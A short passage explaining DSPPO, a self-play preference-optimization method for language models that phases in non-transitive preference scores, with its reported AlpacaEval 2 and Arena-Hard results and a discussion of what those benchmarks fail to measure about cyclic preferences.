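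Huang and colleagues try to make this training more stable with DSPPO, a method that starts with HRC's ordinary scores and gradually adds the circular part, so the model learns broad quality differences first. Their best model had a length-adjusted win rate of 44.75% on AlpacaEval 2 and scored 46.8% on Arena-Hard. They report that it clearly beat models trained by an earlier self-play method with Bradley–Terry or GPM preferences.

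AlpacaEval 2 measures wins against one fixed model, which is closer to IPO's goal than to the Nash goal. A model could score well on it and still lose to another model, or give only one answer where people's preferences form a cycle. To test for these failures, a developer would have to collect human votes on every pair among several answers to the same prompt and compare the trained model's probabilities with those votes.
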